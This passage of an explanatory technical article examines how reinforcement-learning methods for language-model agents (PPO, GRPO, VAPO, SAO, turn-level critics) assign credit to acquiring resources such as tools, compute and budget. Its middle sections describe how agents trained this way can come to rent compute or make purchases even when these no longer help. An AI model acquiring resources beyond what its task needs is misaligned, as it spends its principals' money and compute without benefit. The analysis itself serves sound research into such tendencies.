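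The closest real example comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Marklund and colleagues point to a video from the study in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder, and the agent then stays at the top instead of continuing. This fits their explanation well, but one video can't rule out other errors in the learned reward.

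### Paying only for changes in value

A designer can reward progress without creating this problem. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell introduced *potential-based shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The designer can use an estimate of value as the potential. The agent then receives the change in value, adjusted for the discount, while conflation pays it the value itself on every step.

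In the three-state example, with γ = 1 and the differential values as potentials, getting the tool earns a bonus of 16.76, moving on to the job earns another 2.12, and going back to waiting brings a penalty of 18.88, so the total over a full round is zero. Staying with the tool earns no bonus, so its reward is still −1 per step and the agent has no reason to stay.

The bonuses also cancel when future rewards are discounted. Suppose γ = 0.9, and holding a key has a potential of 5 while every other state has a potential of 0. Picking up the key earns the agent 4.5. If it drops the key on the next step, it loses 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. If it holds the key forever, it loses 0.5 on every later step, and those losses also total 4.5 after discounting.

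The bonuses along any path add up to minus the starting state's potential, as long as the potential is 0 when the episode ends. That total doesn't depend on the policy, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best. This holds even if the designer's potentials are badly wrong, although poor potentials can slow learning. Marklund and colleagues cite a different approach by Knox and colleagues (2024), in which the reward is a penalty equal to how much worse an action is than the best one. This also preserves the best policy when the penalties are exact, but agents trained on approximations did poorly in several tasks.

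If an episode ends while the agent holds the key and the program doesn't subtract the last potential, the agent keeps part of the bonus. The agent is then rewarded for collecting a key just before the end, even though the key has no further use. If the episode stopped only because it reached a time limit set for convenience, the program should keep the potential and bootstrap from the critic's estimate for the final state.

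Shaping also changes the critic's correct estimate for each state to the original value minus the potential. If a key is worth 6 and the potentials account for 5, a critic trained on the shaped reward should value the key at 1. As with RUDDER, a researcher who uses the critic to measure the key's worth has to correct for this, here by adding the 5 back.

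## Do language-model agents learn the value of money and compute in this way?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train one by reinforcement learning, the state is the whole text so far, including tool output and any mention of what the agent holds. Each new token is an action, and the reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that pays for a search or rents server time early in a task is therefore in much the same position as the agent with the key. Whether it learns a value for what it bought depends on the training method, because only some methods include a critic.

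### How PPO passes credit back through the tokens

PPO's actor learns from each token's *advantage*, which measures how much better things went after that token than the critic had predicted. Most PPO systems compute it by *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), a weighted sum of TD errors:

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the TD error for the present token, δ₁ is the error for the next one, and so on, and λ is the trace parameter from eligibility traces. Developers usually set γ = 1 for language models, so only λ determines how quickly the weights shrink. At λ = 0.95, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

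At λ = 1, every weight is 1 and the critic's estimates for later states cancel out, so the advantage is the full return minus the critic's estimate for the current state. The critic's training target is the advantage plus that estimate, which equals the full return. The critic therefore learns by Monte Carlo, without bootstrapping.

Suppose an agent buys a tool 100 tokens before the end of its answer. The tool raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, and the agent succeeds. The credit for the purchase depends on λ and on whether the critic's value estimate reflects the tool's worth.

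| Critic's estimate | Advantage of the purchase, λ = 0.95 | Advantage of the purchase, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.4 to 0.7 at the purchase | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Stays at 0.4 until the reward arrives | 0.004 | 0.60 |

With λ = 0.95 and a good critic, the purchase gets credit for almost exactly the 0.3 it contributed. If the critic doesn't account for the tool, the purchase gets almost no credit. Setting λ = 1 avoids this problem, but the purchase's credit of 0.60 then includes the agent's later good luck, and an irrelevant token just before the purchase also gets 0.60.

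### Learning from whole attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the advantage of an attempt with reward r is

(r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the tokens in an attempt share this one number, so the method can't separate useful steps from useless ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

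A model trained this way can still come to favour acquiring resources. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a programming task. Four of them rent extra compute, and three of those succeed, but only one of the other four does. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success has an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. The advantage averages +0.5 for the attempts that rented compute and −0.5 for the others, so the update makes renting more likely.

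However, no part of the system has estimated what compute is worth. The difference in reward between the two sets of attempts changes the probabilities of some tokens, and the algorithm then discards the rewards. It keeps no estimate of the value of having compute, which TD learning would use as a target for the previous step. An attempt that rents compute and then runs out of time counts as a failure, whereas a bootstrapping critic could give it credit for the state it had reached. The agent's preference for compute is part of its policy, not a value learned by TD.

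GRPO also reinforces pointless purchases made during successful attempts. If a purchase doesn't affect the outcome, its positive and negative advantages cancel out over many groups, but they may not over a few. And if renting compute helped in every training task, GRPO gives the model no reason to stop renting it when it no longer helps, just as PPO gave agents no reason to stop collecting surplus keys.

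Values can also be estimated without training a critic network. *VinePPO*, a 2024 method, splits an answer into steps and runs several new attempts from the text before and after each one. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a step's advantage as the average reward of the attempts that start after it minus the average reward of those that start before it. If 40% of attempts succeed before the agent buys a tool and 70% succeed afterwards, the purchase has an advantage of 0.3. These Monte Carlo estimates come close to measuring a resource's marginal worth directly, but the extra attempts take a lot of compute.

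### Which published methods have a critic?

According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong reasoning results with GRPO in 2025. Critics need extra memory, complicate the software and often estimate value poorly. The *VAPO* paper (2025), from ByteDance, lists DAPO as another successful system without a critic, and Open-Reasoner-Zero as one that kept PPO's critic but replaced GAE with Monte Carlo estimates. VAPO itself uses a critic, as does its predecessor VC-PPO, which Yuan, Yue and colleagues developed in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) for models that reason at length before answering.

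Critics have since come back into use for agents that use tools. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced SAO in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. SAO trains a critic and needs only one attempt per task, whereas GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. In many real settings, an agent gets only one attempt. They report that SAO was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

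Most of these critics don't learn by TD. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the actor's advantages. VAPO, SAO and the experiments by Wei and colleagues also use λ = 1 for the critic. With this setting, the critic learns from complete returns, and only the actor's updates involve bootstrapping.

| Method | Critic | Critic's targets | λ for the actor, with a response of l tokens |
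|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Dr. GRPO, DAPO | No | – | – |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Yes | Full returns | 1 |
| VC-PPO | Yes | Full returns | 0.95 |
| VAPO | Yes | Full returns | 1 − 1/(0.05l) |
| SAO | Yes | Full returns | 1 − 1/(1.5l) |

Yuan and colleagues chose full returns because at λ = 0.95 the final reward has practically no effect on the targets for early tokens. That is true of a single update, but repeated bootstrapping would eventually carry the reward back, as it did on the fourteen trips to the door. At λ = 0.95, the reward moves back only about 20 tokens per round, so a 10,000-token answer would need roughly 500 rounds, even if the critic fitted every target exactly.

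In VAPO and SAO, the actor's λ rises with the length of the response, but VAPO relies far more on the critic. For a long response, the final outcome's weight in the first token's advantage is about e^(−1/α), where α is the constant that multiplies l in the table. This weight is 0.000000002 for VAPO and 0.51 for SAO. If an agent acquires a resource at the start of a task, VAPO's actor therefore gets almost no credit for it unless the critic's estimate soon rises. Under SAO, the final outcome has about half the weight.

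### How accurate are these critics?

*VinePPO* (2024) measured the accuracy of an ordinary PPO critic on reasoning problems. It again used an average over 256 continuations as the reference value for each step, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. It often rated hopeless states as good and vice versa. VinePPO's own estimates were correct 70–90% of the time and were consistently good at identifying the best of five possible next steps. The paper suggests that the critic memorised early steps, which resembled its training data, and generalised poorly to later, more varied ones.

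The comparison slightly favours VinePPO, which obtains its estimates in the same way as the reference values. The reference values are also noisy, so where the true success rate is 50%, even a perfect critic would be counted as correct a little under 90% of the time. But 65% is well below that, and even errors of 0.05 matter. If the estimates with and without a tool are each off by 0.05 in opposite directions, the tool can seem to make no difference when it actually raises the chance of success by 0.1.

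Yuan and colleagues found that the critic's estimates are systematically wrong at the start of training. Developers commonly initialise the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimates therefore rise as an answer gets longer, even if the reasoning hasn't improved. Each rise produces a positive TD error, and these errors add up to a large positive advantage for early tokens. The model's answers became much shorter, and it scored 5.6% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students.

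Their remedy is to train the critic before the actor. The model generates answers without changing its policy, and the critic learns from their full returns. Combined with the separate values of λ, this raised the AIME score to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. Without the separate values, the score was 29.4%. The length of critic pretraining also affected the results. After 100 steps of actor training, the score was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the critic overfitted during the longest pretraining.

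VAPO added further changes and reached 60% on AIME 2024. Its score fell to 11% without the critic's pretraining, 33% without the separate values of λ, and 45% with a fixed λ for the actor. These drops are strong evidence that the critic's training matters, but test scores don't show how close the critic's estimates are to the real success rates.

The advantage of a critic also depends on how much data the actor gets per update. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally outperformed GRPO when each update used few attempts, because the critic reduced noise. More attempts also reduce noise, but they don't remove the critic's errors. In mathematics, with 1,024 or more attempts per update, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and matched the others. For agents working in a computer terminal, GRPO needed 2,048 attempts per update to match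 PPO, though the researchers trained each of those settings only once.

Their critics also received information that the actor did not, which in mathematics included the correct answer and a worked solution. This can make a critic more accurate, but its estimates are harder to interpret. The extra information may show that a search will be useless, even when the agent has good reason to run it.

As further precautions, SAO updates the critic twice for each actor update and freezes the critic's attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to one another), where Hou and colleagues had traced the instability in its training. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, SAO raised a model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved GRPO. Much may depend on the critic's extensive pretraining. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without a pretrained critic and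 found that it did worse than GRPO on reasoning tasks but better on tasks with several rounds of tool use.

### Critics that score whole turns

An agent interacts with its tools in *turns*. In each turn, the model writes a response, and the environment replies, perhaps with a web page or an error message. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this structure makes values hard to learn token by token. Within a response, the state grows by one token at a time, but between responses the environment adds a whole block of text at once. Their critic estimates value once per turn, after the environment's message and before the model's response, and treats the entire response as one action.

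Counting steps in turns rather than tokens greatly reduces the number of steps between acquiring a resource and using it. Suppose an agent buys access to a database and benefits from it 20 turns later, with 200 tokens in each response. At γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a TD error at that point has a weight of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, if each step is a turn, but 0.95⁴⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero, if each step is a token.

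Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *VETTA*. Their critic has one output for turns and another for tokens. The turn output determines a response's overall credit, and the token output shifts credit between parts of the response without changing the average. They used γ = λ = 1 for tokens and γ = λ = 0.95 for turns, and trained each output on targets computed with its own settings. The turn output therefore bootstraps, which makes it the closest of these critics to the TD learners in earlier sections. It also discounts, so a reward of 1 that arrives on the twentieth turn from now is worth 0.38.

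They compared five methods on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes where a wrong move can be impossible to undo.

| Method | Success on Sokoban with reward only for solving it |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% |
| PPO with a critic for tokens | 35.4% |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state and has no critic | 63.8% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% |
| VETTA | 84.9% |

The differences were smaller elsewhere. On a simulated shopping site, the larger model reached 76.0% with VETTA and 74.8% with token-level PPO. Hou and colleagues report that estimating values for whole steps made their agents worse, so turn-level critics don't reliably improve every system. Chen and colleagues calculated their margins of error from repeated tests of the same trained models, so the margins don't include variation between training runs.

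One of their results complicates the link between critics and performance. Agents trained with a critic that had only the first two of the original model's 28 layers were more successful than those trained with a full-size critic, on both tasks where they compared the two. Either the small critic estimates values better, perhaps because it is easier to train, or the critic's accuracy matters less than one might expect. Task success alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

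Turn-level critics must also distinguish termination from truncation. *T2SPO* (2026) does so, but VETTA uses a final value of 0 in both cases. If an agent has just bought something useful when it reaches a turn limit that isn't part of the task, VETTA's critic is trained as if the purchase could bring no further reward.

### When the model can see its budget

The most direct evidence on money and compute would come from showing an agent how much it has left, changing only that number, and recording the critic's value estimate. No published study appears to report this measurement for a budget of money, tokens or tool calls, though it could easily be hidden in an appendix, and several studies come close.

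Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. Depending on the experiment, the budget limited tokens, calls to other programs, or steps. Untrained models still struggled to succeed within the budget. Training with penalties for exceeding it substantially improved success within the budget, and the agents adapted how much they used to budgets that had not occurred in training. But the researchers trained with Dr. GRPO, which has no critic, so the agents learned to adapt without any function that estimated the value of another call.

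Two of the reward schemes in that study do learn a penalty for exceeding the budget. Each training budget has its own penalty, which rises when the agent overspends too often. This penalty resembles marginal worth, but it is set by what is needed to keep overspending rare, and it can be high even if one more call would hardly improve the chance of success.

In *BAGEN* (2026), models state in words whether they can finish a task within a token limit and, if so, how many more tokens they will need. A model could make these forecasts perfectly without any estimate of how much an extra thousand tokens would help. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), the model has $10,000 for 500 questions and sees a price for each web search, which the researchers vary from $0 to $10,000. At $20, it can afford one search per question. The experiment measures how often the model decides to search, which doesn't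 show whether a critic was used in its training.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple, because the budget is just text. A researcher could take an agent trained with a critic and a visible budget, change "12 calls left" to "13 calls left" partway through a task, and record the change in the critic's estimate. The environment would also have to enforce the new limit. The paired-run test described earlier would then measure the extra call's actual value. Repeating this for budgets from 0 upwards would show whether the critic's estimate rises with each of the first few calls but not with the hundredth.

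### What the developers of closed models have not disclosed

*VAPO* credits OpenAI's o1 with introducing long reasoning before an answer, but cites DeepSeek-R1 for a published training algorithm. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1's training included a critic. The public literature doesn't establish which closed models were trained with a critic, what γ and λ their developers used, whether the critic's input included budgets or account balances, or how accurate its estimates were. Yuan and colleagues report using VC-PPO for an internal ByteDance model that scored 74% on AIME, so at least one closed model had a critic, but they give no details of its estimates.

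An open model can be released without the critic used to train it. *Li²SAO* describes SAO's pretrained critic as closed-source, so outside researchers can't test how it values a tool or a larger budget.

An agent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it learned the value of compute through temporal-difference learning. A model that rents extra compute at every opportunity may have learned to do so from a critic's estimates or from comparisons between whole attempts. It may also have learned this before any reinforcement learning, from text in which people explain that more compute helps. The critic may not be available to examine, because developers can release a model trained with PPO without it.
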